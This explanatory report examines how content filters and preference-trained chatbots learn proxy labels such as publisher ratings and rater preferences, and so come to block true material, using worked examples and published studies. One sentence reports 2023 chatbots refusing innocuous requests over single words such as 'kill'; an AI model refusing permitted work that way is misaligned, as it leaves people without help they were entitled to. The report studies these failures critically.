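# How Content Filters Trained on Loose Proxies for Truth Come to Block True Material, and How to Detect It

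## What is a content filter trained to predict, and when does it overreach?

A content filter blocks, hides, down-ranks or refuses material based on a score it has learned to compute. Social networks run filters over posts, and AI companies run them over what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the earliest automated tools matched posts against lists of keywords or the digital fingerprints of known files, and that users got past them with small changes. Platforms then turned to models that learn from examples.

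A content filter learns from training examples, each labeled with a category or preference, to predict the labels of new material. Checking whether a statement is true takes time and expertise, so labels often record a proxy for truth, such as the publisher's reputation, a reviewer's opinion that a post broke the rules, or a rater's preference for one answer over another. A filter can predict these labels almost perfectly and still block many true statements.

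### One post on its way through

Suppose a nurse writes on a social network, "Three people fainted at our clinic this week after their flu shot", and this is true.

The platform starts from a policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides such policies into definitions of what is forbidden, reasons for forbidding it, and detailed enforcement rules. It counts 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Suppose the nurse's platform forbids "health misinformation".

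People then have to turn the policy into labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy makers at Meta first label a few hundred representative examples, which define the "ground truth". Training expert reviewers to that standard takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. The term "ground truth" can mislead newcomers, because in machine learning it means whatever answer the evaluator treats as correct. Here that is the policy makers' reading of their own policy, so the label doesn't depend on whether anybody fainted at the clinic unless the policy requires a reviewer to find out.

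Yee's *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science* lists four groups that usually label the data: experts such as journalists and researchers, paid members of the public, companies, and government bodies. All of them already have intuitions about what misinformation is. Before any algorithm runs, the filter's builders treat a small and usually unrepresentative set of those intuitions as legitimate, and annotators apply that set to the data.

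Builders often settle for a proxy label, which stands in for the property they care about. Google's developer page *Datasets* recommends direct labels but acknowledges that they are often unavailable, and it advises checking carefully that a proxy is close enough. With news, a common proxy is the publisher's rating, which every article inherits. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) points out that an article may not deserve its publisher's label. If the nurse's words had appeared on a badly rated local website, they could have inherited that rating as their label. Such a proxy is loosely truth-linked, meaning that it correlates with falsity but also depends on something else, such as source, tone, topic or how unwelcome the statement is.

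In training, the model adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit the labels. Given a new post, it then computes a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the post violates the policy. The filter acts when

score ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. Liu and colleagues set τ on labelled examples kept aside for the purpose, so as to catch enough violations without too many mistakes, or to balance the costs of the two. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* is explicit that a human chooses this number and that training does not. If the nurse's post scores 0.83, it stays up under a threshold of 0.9 and comes down under a threshold of 0.8, with no change in the post or the model.

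Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. In this report, "block" covers hiding, demoting and refusing as well as deleting. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts still write the policies, train the models and make the hardest decisions, and the company compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it act. This comparison is a reasonable way to check whether a system applies the policy, but it tests for truth only to the extent that the reviewers checked for it.

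### Three kinds of filter

The nurse's post went through a trained classifier, the oldest of the three designs relevant here. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It is trained on posts marked safe and unsafe, and has to infer the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common.

With a prompted language model, the platform puts the written policy and the post into one prompt, and the model returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. The platform can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need new labels and another round of training. Human labels are still used, mostly at other stages. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. Palla and colleagues note that teams often compare the model's decisions with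 human labels to check whether a prompt conveys what the policy's writers intended. The written policy also doesn't include what happened at the clinic, so a model with "no health misinformation" in its prompt still has to predict whether the nurse's post is misinformation.

Companies combine these two designs. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out material about biology or self-harm and a slower reasoning model to review it. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy, which is one reason to expect classifiers to stay in use.

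The remaining design is the preference-trained language model, a chatbot whose own training leads it to give some answers and withhold others. There may be no post to delete, because the statement never appears. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual method. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that

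P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier version. Truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice and reward it.

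In an example from the same survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

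Developers can also build a policy into the reward. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method that penalises answers that violate the company's safety policies, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. In one example, a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to set off a firework charge. The newer model declines to give the figures and offers a safety checklist. The policy concerns what somebody might do with the figures, so being correct would not make them more acceptable.

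### False, misleading, harmful

We are supposing that the nurse's statement is true. It may still mislead, because some people faint at any injection, and a reader who doesn't think of that may conclude that this vaccine is dangerous. It might also do harm if readers then skip the vaccine.

These questions can have different answers, and they need different evidence: about the clinic, about what readers come to believe, and about what they do next. The label "health misinformation" combines them into one yes-or-no judgment. An annotator who applies it because the post might discourage vaccination gives the model the same training signal as one who has caught a fabrication.

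Scholars also disagree about what "misinformation" means. Nearly all of them define it as false information, Yee reports, but some include anything false *or* misleading, and ordinary people's judgments depend more on whether something is misleading or relevant than on whether it is true. A person can mislead with only true statements by leaving out a critical detail.

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* offers a tidier scheme, built on falseness and harm:

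- Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm.
- Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm.
- Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public.

All malinformation is true. A filter that removes someone's home address, posted to frighten them, blocks true material and is working as intended. So a filter that blocks something true has not necessarily malfunctioned. The nurse's post fits none of the three definitions, because it is true and the nurse meant no harm. An annotator can still label it misinformation, and people disagree about whether platforms should ever block posts that are true but misleading.

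### Two senses of scope creep

A filter has scope creep when it catches material it wasn't meant to catch. People use the term for two situations with different causes, even though it suggests slow growth.

One kind of overreach is present from launch and results from the filter's labels, training or threshold. Meta illustrates it with three images. The first carries a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first and differs only by a menu bar along the top. The third looks almost the same, but two small changes of wording make its headline accurate. A system tuned aggressively enough to catch every copy of the false headline is liable to catch the accurate version too. Chatbots have had a similar problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a separate work from the survey of the same name, describes several prominent models of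 2023 that refused innocuous requests over single words such as "kill". Such refusals have since become less prominent.

The other is widening after launch, when a filter that started within its bounds later reaches past them. Somebody may lower the threshold or add a clause to the policy, but the filter can also widen without a decision by anyone in charge. Meta, for example, trains its technology on every decision its human reviewers make. If reviewers on the nurse's platform, tired or anxious in a bad flu season, begin to remove true reports of side effects, a filter trained in that way will learn to remove them too. Platforms also revise their guidelines, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabeling existing data is often impractical, so a model may be learning from two versions of a policy at once.

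Both senses depend on what the filter was meant to catch, according to its stated purpose. If the platform openly decides to remove true posts that discourage vaccination, removing the nurse's post is not scope creep, even though it blocks a true statement. A filter's scope can also creep in ways unrelated to truth, for instance when it starts deleting mild insults. Because scope creep and the blocking of true statements only partly overlap, anyone who wants to measure how often a filter blocks true statements has to count those cases separately.

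### Counting the true statements a filter blocks

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, an annotator has labeled each post, and someone has also checked whether it is true.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, labelled acceptable | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| True, labelled misinformation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False, labelled misinformation | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| False, labelled acceptable | 2 | 8 | 10 |
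| All posts | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The *block rate on true items* is the share of true posts that the filter blocks. The filter blocks 90 of the 900 true posts, so the rate is 10%. This rate matters to the nurse because it is the chance that a true post will be blocked.

The *true share of blocked items* is the percentage of removed posts that are true. Here, 90 of the 180 removed posts are true, so the share is 50%. The share also depends on how common false posts are on a platform, so it can differ greatly between two platforms that run the same filter.

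Engineers would normally call such mistakes "false positives", meaning items that the filter flagged and should not have. The false positive rate depends on whether it is measured against the labels or against the truth. The filter blocked 12 of the 810 posts that annotators had marked acceptable, or about 1.5%, but it blocked 90 of the 900 true posts, or 10%. Only 10 blocked posts were both true and marked acceptable. Measured against the labels, the other 80 blocked true posts count as correct blocks.

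A developer who tested this filter in the ordinary way would correctly report that it agreed with the labels on 96.6% of posts. More training might raise that figure to 100%. The filter would then block all 100 of the true posts that annotators had labelled misinformation. Its false positive rate against the labels would fall to zero, but the share of true posts it blocked would rise from 10% to about 11%.

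## Why does an accurate predictor of a loose label block true statements?

More training made that filter block more true posts because the truth of a post plays no part in training.

Write x for the text of a post, T for whether it is true, and L for its label, with L = 1 for "misinformation" and L = 0 for "acceptable". For a post that the filter scores s, a common training rule charges a penalty of −log(s) when L = 1 and −log(1 − s) when L = 0. Suppose the training data contain 100 posts that the filter can't tell apart, and annotators labelled 70 of them misinformation. The total penalty is −70 log(s) − 30 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for any text therefore approaches

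P(L = 1 | x),

the probability that an annotator would label such a text misinformation. A filter for falsehood would need P(T = false | x). Training brings the score near that second quantity only to the extent that annotators tied the label to falsehood. The same goes for a reward model and its raters.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the exact relation between the two probabilities. Let q(x) stand for P(T = false | x). Let w(x) be the chance that annotators wrongly label a true post with text x misinformation, and m(x) the chance that they miss a false one. Then

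P(L = 1 | x) = (1 − m(x)) · q(x) + w(x) · (1 − q(x)).

The first product covers false posts that annotators labelled misinformation, and the second covers true posts that they gave the same label. The harm from these wrong labels depends largely on how w varies from post to post.

### Random errors mostly wash out

Suppose tired annotators press the wrong button 20% of the time, whatever the post. Then w and m are both 0.2, and the score is 0.2 + 0.6q. A post that is 10% likely to be false scores 0.26, one that is 50% likely scores 0.50, and one that is 90% likely scores 0.74. Perfect labels would rank the posts in the same order.

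The scores do crowd towards the middle. No score can exceed 0.8, so at τ = 0.9 this filter would never block anything. Its builders would have to adjust any threshold other than 0.5. To block posts that are at least 90% likely to be false, for example, they would have to lower τ to 0.74.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how such errors affect a small model that sorts messages, for example by which department should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels and left the test labels clean. With clean training labels, the model got 86.9% of the test items right. Random errors in 10% of the training labels made no detectable difference, errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7. The model also became underconfident, as expected if its scores had moved towards the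 middle.

### The filter learns patterned errors

Suppose annotators distrust anger. They wrongly label 60% of true angry posts as misinformation, but only 5% of true calm ones, and they miss 10% of false posts of either kind. A filter that accurately predicts the probability of a misinformation label gives 0.63 to an angry post that is 10% likely to be false, and 0.475 to a calm post that is 50% likely to be false. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the angry post, even though it is probably true, and lets the calm one through. No threshold blocks the calm post without also blocking the angry one. If the same annotators labelled a million more posts, the filter would only estimate the 0.63 more precisely.

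Not every error that depends on the post does this. Some posts are hard to judge, and annotators may mislabel them in both directions. Menon and colleagues prove that if true and false posts with the same text are equally likely to be mislabeled, and that chance stays below 50%, a threshold of 0.5 still picks out the posts that are more likely false than true. The ranking may change, and other thresholds may go wrong. But at a threshold of 0.5, the danger to true statements comes from lopsided errors, like those of the annotators who distrust anger.

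In another run, Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with whichever wrong answer was easiest to confuse with the right one. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. These were single runs on synthetic messages, and they used the test items to decide which answers were confusable, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, ordinary labelling disagreements seem to follow a similar pattern. When a second language model relabelled the test items, about half of its disagreements over which option to choose fell on the same confusable answers.

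Collecting more labels makes up for random errors much better than for systematic ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) splits a model's test error into a part that shrinks as labels of any quality accumulate and a part that comes from the labeler's systematic mistakes and shrinks only with expert labels. By the paper's formula, when the two answers are equally common, a yes-or-no label that is wrong at random 20% of the time is worth about 0.28 of a correct one, so a builder can make up for such errors by collecting between three and four times as many labels.

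They tested the systematic case on medical images by using a large model to label the images and training smaller networks on its labels. On tissue images, six networks all levelled off at almost the same performance, although the largest had eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. Once a network had about 100 expert-labelled images, adding the machine-labelled ones made it worse.

Systematic errors did more damage than random errors at the same rate on the tissue images and on photographs of skin, but slightly less on chest X-rays. The chest X-ray labeler could only tell normal from abnormal, but that judgment still carried some information about each of the many diagnoses. So whether a biased label is worse than a noisy one depends on how much information the biased label still carries about the target.

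### Ten thousand posts

Labels inherited from a publisher are an extreme case. For a badly rated source, w = 1 and m = 0, since every article gets the label, true or false. For every other source, w = 0 and m = 1. If the text reveals the source, the equation yields a score of 1 for the badly rated source and 0 for the rest, whatever q is. Menon and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by requiring w + m to be less than 1, because the score here holds no information about whether a particular article is true.

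Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false. Unreliable sources publish 1,000 of the posts, including 300 of the false ones. A filter predicts the source label perfectly and blocks everything from those sources.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable source, blocked | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Other source, let through | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| All posts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

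The filter scores 100% when measured against its labels but 91% when measured against the truth, because it correctly blocks 300 false posts and lets through 8,800 true ones. It also blocks 700 of the 9,500 true posts, or 7.4%, which make up 70% of everything it blocks. It misses 200 of the 500 false posts. A filter that blocked nothing would score 95% against the truth.

A post from an unreliable source is more than thirteen times as likely to be false as a post from elsewhere (30% against 2.2%), so a builder might reasonably choose this label. But false posts are rare enough overall that most posts from unreliable sources are still true.

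The builder also cannot fix the filter by moving the threshold. Every blocked post scores 1 and every other post scores 0, so any τ between 0 and 1 blocks the same thousand posts. For a perfect predictor, the block rate on true items equals the share of true items that carry the label, and no improvement to the model can change it.

A second filter that blocked only the 300 false posts from unreliable sources would classify 98% of posts correctly. But it would score only 93% against the source labels, because it would differ from them on 700 posts. A developer who chose between the two filters by their accuracy on labelled test data would pick the first, which blocks 700 true posts.

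### Measurement before prediction

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to machine learning. They distinguish a construct, which is what one wants to measure, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into data. They ask whether the measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results, and valid, meaning that it captures the construct.

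Height illustrates the difference. Repeated readings from a ruler vary a little, but their average approaches the person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging many such reports doesn't remove the exaggeration. Publisher labels are like the heights on dating websites. They are highly reliable, because anyone who looks up the same rating list gets the same answer, but that consistency is not evidence that they measure falsehood.

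Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, two of which are especially useful here. Discriminant validity fails when a measurement varies with something other than the construct, as a misinformation label does if it follows tone or source. Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct, which can mislead when the measurements share an error. Two tools for predicting crime may agree because both treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, two filters trained on the same list of publisher ratings would agree about the 700 true posts.

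In one of their cases, some American health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting who would cost the most, on the assumption that cost reflects need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. In one model, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. Predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected this, because the costs themselves were unequal. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, whose errors can also be random or systematic.

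In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tell developers to separate measurement, where someone decides what data will stand for the target, from prediction, where a model learns to predict those data. Held-out test data can check only the prediction step. Because the target itself is missing from the data, checking the measurement step takes other evidence, such as comparison with several different proxies. The paper lists five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that assume the proxy and the target are the same.

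### Facts outside the text

Even with a perfectly valid label, a filter may be unable to tell from a post whether it is true. Some properties of a post are internal, meaning that anyone can judge them from the post itself, such as whether it contains an insult or shows nudity. Others are external because they depend on facts outside the post, such as who wrote it or whether a photograph is genuine. Truth is usually external. The nurse's sentence about the clinic may be true when the nurse posts it and false when somebody else does, but a filter that sees only the words must give both posts the same score.

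Suppose 1,000 posts make this claim in words the filter can't tell apart, and investigators establish that 600 are inventions. A filter trained on the investigators' labels gives every post a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 it blocks them all, including 400 true reports, and with a threshold of 0.7 it blocks none. Every label is correct, but the wording doesn't contain the information the filter needs to tell true reports from inventions.

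A text-only filter therefore has to rely on features of the text that happen to correlate with falsehood, such as tone, topic, phrasing and familiar names. Real misinformation datasets contain such correlations.

In 2021 a commenter on an online forum about AI suggested a way to detect propaganda for false claims. A language model would write propaganda for 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. A network would learn to tell the two sets apart and could then flag text that resembled the false set. The labels would be correct if the builders had checked the claims, but the network would still have to tell the sets apart by their writing. It might learn that arguments for false claims tend to be vaguer, and then flag vague arguments for true claims too.

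The reply raised a different objection, that propaganda usually isn't false, at least not in a way that people of every party could verify. It works by choosing which facts to emphasise and how to present them. The person replying expected each faction to train filters that removed the other factions' material. If partisans did the labelling, w would be high for true statements that helped their opponents, and the filter would learn to block those statements.

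### How far memory and search help

The division between internal and external is less clear for language models, because they learn many facts in training. A model can reject "Paris is the capital of Germany" without looking anything up.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how much a model's verdicts depend on this kind of memory. They asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to judge 2,554 real claims without any evidence, then asked again with names, dates and places masked. The share of true claims that it judged true fell from 42% to 13%, so as a filter it would have blocked 58% of the true claims before masking and 87% after. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and the model now answered "false" to nearly everything.

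Masking also removes information needed to check a claim, so some loss was to be expected. But GPT-2-XL, which was trained before nearly all of the events, moved towards "true" under the same masking. Lu and Setiawan conclude that the newer model had mostly been recognising outcomes memorised in training. Such a model is poorly suited to judging the nurse's post, which concerns an event it can't have memorised.

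Search can supply some of the missing facts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models thousands of claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Web search helped moderately, while summaries of PolitiFact's own articles helped enormously. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the collection covered the claims being tested. Much of the gain from the summaries therefore came from looking up answers people had already worked out. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones use search better.

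Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested more recent models on facts that had changed since their training, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Search raised their accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. The remaining mistakes often came from careless reading. One model searched for the head of PayPal, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the name of a man who had been replaced five months earlier. A filter that made this mistake could block a true post naming the new chief executive. One open model accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when that page was in its prompt.

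These facts were all on public record, but a filter often has to act before a record exists. On 2,513 claims, Lu and Setiawan found that Qwen3-14B was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence published before the claim, and 84.4% when later evidence was allowed. For 54% of the claims, they found no evidence they could date to before the claim, although some undated pages may have been early enough. For the nurse's post, a search would probably return pages about flu vaccine safety, which could help a reader put the report in context but wouldn't show whether three people had fainted at the clinic.

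Letting the filter search online also doesn't change what it is trained to predict. With evidence e added to the text, the score approaches P(L = 1 | x, e), which is still the probability of the label. If the label is a publisher's rating, the most useful evidence a filter could find is the rating itself. A filter that found it would match its labels even when the text gave no hint of the source, and on the platform with 10,000 posts it would block the same 700 true ones.

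## What do misinformation classifiers learn from publisher ratings and fact-checks?

The 700 true posts in that example were mislabeled because of who published them. Labels can also come from judgments about individual articles or claims, which take more work and lead to different errors. Verhoeven and colleagues sort misinformation datasets by whether the labels are based on publishers, articles or claims.

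| What people judge | Procedure | Cost | Main departures from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim | Fact-checkers investigate one statement, usually taken from a longer text | High for each claim | The statement can lose the context that settles its meaning, and fact-checkers choose what to check |
| An article | Experts read the whole article and give an overall verdict | High for each article | One false claim can outweigh many true ones |
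| A publisher | Experts rate the publisher's record, and all its articles inherit the rating | Low for each article | True articles from a badly rated publisher count as unreliable |

Someone would have to call the clinic to label the nurse's post properly, but a single publisher rating can label thousands of articles. That is why many of the largest datasets rely on publisher ratings.

Dataset builders also mix labels for claims, articles and publishers. Some apply the verdict on one claim to the whole article that contains it. Others fill the "false" class with articles that fact-checkers debunked and the "true" class with whatever a few mainstream publishers printed, so "true" means only that an article came from one of those publishers.

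Fact-checkers' verdicts lose detail when they are converted into labels. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gathered 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and converted the many rating scales into five grades. To test language models, they then reduced the five grades to two. A claim rated "half-true" became "partly false/misleading" in the first conversion and "false" in the second. A classifier trained on the two-grade labels would get the same signal from a half-true claim as from a fabrication.

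### How well a publisher's rating fits its articles

Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, compared publisher ratings with checks of individual articles. They drew 1,000 articles on American politics from ten days in February 2018, half of them from publishers that the rating company NewsGuard considered credible and half from publishers that it did not. Two doctoral students in journalism, one a former professional fact-checker, compared the articles' claims with existing fact-checks, official records and reputable news reports. They set aside articles that were off topic, politically neutral or impossible to verify. For 662 of the remaining articles, the publisher also had a clear political side:

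| | Article mostly true | Article partly or mostly false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher rated unreliable | 250 | 118 | 368 |
| Publisher rated reliable | 222 | 72 | 294 |

The rating matched the verdict on the article 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. A filter that predicted the rating perfectly would block 250 of the 472 true articles, or 53%, and 68% of the articles it blocked would be true. The 53% is partly due to the sample's design, which gave badly rated and well-rated publishers equal shares. On a platform where most articles come from well-rated publishers, the same filter would block a smaller share of the true ones.

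The students were not especially lenient. They rated an article "partly false" if even one major claim was exaggerated, speculative or out of context, and very few articles were mostly false. Some publisher ratings matched the students' results well. Of 63 articles from the badly rated *Palmer Report*, 47 failed the check. But 64 of 76 articles from *Bipartisan Report*, also badly rated, were mostly true, while 32 of 79 from the well-rated *News Busters* were not.

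In this sample, a publisher's political side matched the leaning of its articles 95% of the time, but knowing the publisher helped very little in judging whether an article was true.

Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on the article-level verdicts, using features such as sentence structure, emotional tone and words for political groups. It was right 74.5% of the time. An earlier classifier with the same features and algorithm reached 87.9% against publisher labels, though it was trained on far more articles. So these features seem to predict the publisher's rating better than they predict whether the article is true.

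The new classifier correctly labeled 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones. A filter that blocked nothing would have shown almost the same gap, because about 80% of the left-leaning articles were mostly true, against 64% of the right-leaning ones. This makes the gap weaker evidence of political bias than the paper takes it to be. The classifier also called articles credible about equally often on both sides. To tell whether it blocks true articles from the right more often, we would need to know the share of true articles it blocks on each side. Adjusting the features so that they looked alike for left and right reduced the accuracy gap to 2.4 points.

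Publisher ratings did much better in a study of vaccine posts. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, collected tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that linked to news sites and gave each tweet its site's rating. People who judged the tweets' own claims disagreed with that rating on 17% of 256 tweets in one set and 15% of 150 in another. The researchers had found the larger set by searching for claims from fact-checks and news agency stories. This probably favoured clear cases, but it doesn't explain the good result on the smaller set. The subject of the posts may matter more, since a partisan site can publish accurate political news with a slant, whereas a site that promotes vaccine conspiracies may publish fewer accurate stories about vaccines.

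An inherited label can also be wrong for an individual tweet. If someone links to an unreliable article to debunk it, the tweet still inherits the misinformation label.

*Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2022) matches about 317,000 medical articles and blog posts with 3,500 claims that fact-checkers had examined. A match between an article and a claim counts as true if the article supports a true claim or rejects a false one.

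| Source rating | Matches that count as true | Matches that count as false | Mostly unknown verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| Reliable | 20% | 17% | 63% |

Excluding unknown verdicts, about 44% of the matches from unreliable sources were true, compared with 54% from reliable ones. This difference is small, but the models that made the matches made many mistakes. The model that decided whether an article supported or rejected a claim was right on only 73% of test items. Mistaking support for rejection turns a true match into a false one, and such errors make reliable and unreliable sources look more alike than they are. The dataset is better evidence that both kinds of source carry true and false claims than of the exact proportions.

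### Recognising the publisher

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) asked whether classifiers trained on publisher ratings learn anything about unreliable news in general. They used a large collection of articles from 2018 and RoBERTa, a language model then often adapted for classification. Researchers usually test such a model on a random sample of articles held out from training, so the same publishers appear in both training and testing. Tested this way, RoBERTa matched the publisher's rating 96.9% of the time.

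The researchers then tested the model on articles from publishers excluded from its training data. Accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which publishers they excluded. The model did better on new sites that resembled training sites with the same rating.

In another test, they shuffled the ratings among the publishers, so the labels no longer reflected reliability. RoBERTa still predicted the label of 95.0% of the test articles. It could only have done this by identifying each publisher from its writing and associating it with its arbitrary label. The score of 96.9% with the real ratings is therefore hardly any evidence that a model has learned what unreliable news looks like.

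Filters trained on publisher ratings can block true articles. In September 2018 the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate and much like the coverage on well-rated sites that day, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the site Media Bias/Fact Check had given the *Daily Mail* a low rating. A filter that has learned to recognise the newspaper will block the story. It may also block articles from a new local site if they resemble those of a badly rated publisher.

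RoBERTa is an old model, but newer, larger studies have found similar weaknesses. Verhoeven and colleagues built a benchmark to test classifiers on new years, events, topics and publishers, among other changes. Their baseline model did better than they expected on articles from a familiar publisher but a different year. It had particular trouble with unfamiliar kinds of publisher, and also did worse on publishers with few articles in the training data.

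### Forty words

Shortcuts are features that predict a label without bearing on truth. They appear in many datasets in which people checked individual claims, not only in those labeled by publisher ratings.

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 misinformation datasets with about 121 million entries in all. They examined 45 of them more closely, 36 made up of short claims and nine of longer passages.

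For their first test, they took the 40 most common words in each dataset, after removing words such as "the" and "of", and trained a simple classifier to predict "true" or "false" from those words alone. The classifier had no outside knowledge and no access to whole sentences, so if it did much better than guessing, the labels must have been tied to particular words. They flagged six of the claim datasets and six of the nine datasets of longer passages.

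TruthSeeker2023, one of the six claim datasets, is a large collection of tweets. Nearly all of its tweets that mention politicians are labeled false, and the labels vary more only for tweets about Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines", "immunity", "pfizer" or "michigan" are consistently labeled false, while those containing "marijuana", "wealth" or "terrorism" are always labeled true. A classifier trained on this dataset could score well by treating a senator's name as evidence of falsehood. If used as a filter, it would then block accurate reports of how the senator voted.

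Those labels could all be correct, and the problem may be which tweets were collected. If hardly any of them are true tweets about politicians, a model has little to learn from that would show it such tweets exist. In that case, it would help to add more of them, but not to check the labels more carefully.

The test shows that a shortcut is available, but a particular model may not use it. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that models do. In FakeNewsNet, which draws on fact-checks of politics and celebrity gossip, the words most typical of unreliable articles included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". A simple model given only the words in the headlines was right about 78% of the time. A much more capable model given both the headlines and the articles was right 81% of the time, so it gained very little from the rest of the text.

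### Dates

In their second test, Thibault and colleagues tried to predict labels from dates. For datasets of tweets, they used the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on the time of posting. These digits alone predicted the labels of two well-known datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, with a score above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Three collections of longer passages also had severe problems of this kind.

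This happens when builders collect their true and false examples at different times. Even without dates, a text classifier can tell the examples apart by the events people were discussing that month. If most of the false examples come from the week of a hurricane, it can learn to treat hurricanes as a sign of falsehood, and true reports about the next hurricane will then score badly. Most datasets either passed this test or had no dates to check.

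### Claims that nobody could check

The third test was whether anyone could judge the claims. Eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and sorted them by what they would need to check them. For example, no one can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Each expert found that they could not assess at least half of the claims they read without searching for more information. The researchers' standard was that at least 75% of a dataset's claims should be checkable, and most of the datasets fell short even with a web search. Longer passages were more often checkable because they include more context.

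A small classifier that can't search has to judge these claims by topic, tone and names, just as it does with the nurse's post.

Some claim-level labels are also wrong for the text they are attached to. Thibault and colleagues had an early 2024 version of GPT-4 judge claims with the help of web search, and two experts then read its reasoning in 100 cases where it disagreed with labels based on PolitiFact's verdicts. Both experts found the reasoning valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact had correctly marked a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the dataset included only the statement, which was true on its own. A text filter trained on that example learns to block a true sentence.

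### True news in a machine's style

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found another shortcut, based on writing style. They trained ten detectors on true articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT. The detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's false articles. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. On celebrity news, the detectors flagged between 42% and 76% of these true paraphrases as fake, compared with between 7% and 20% of true articles by people.

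The training data held no true articles by ChatGPT, so machine authorship was a perfect sign of falsehood. After the researchers added true paraphrases by ChatGPT to the training data, the detectors flagged only 5% to 11% of the true paraphrases in the test. The detectors also got better at catching false articles by people, perhaps because they relied less on the machine's style.

These detectors and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are both out of date, and the repair worked on paraphrases by the same model that had supplied the new training examples. But the problem can recur whenever the first examples of a new writing style in a dataset are false. If the nurse had asked a chatbot to tidy up the post about the clinic, a detector like these would have been more likely to block it, even if the facts stayed the same.

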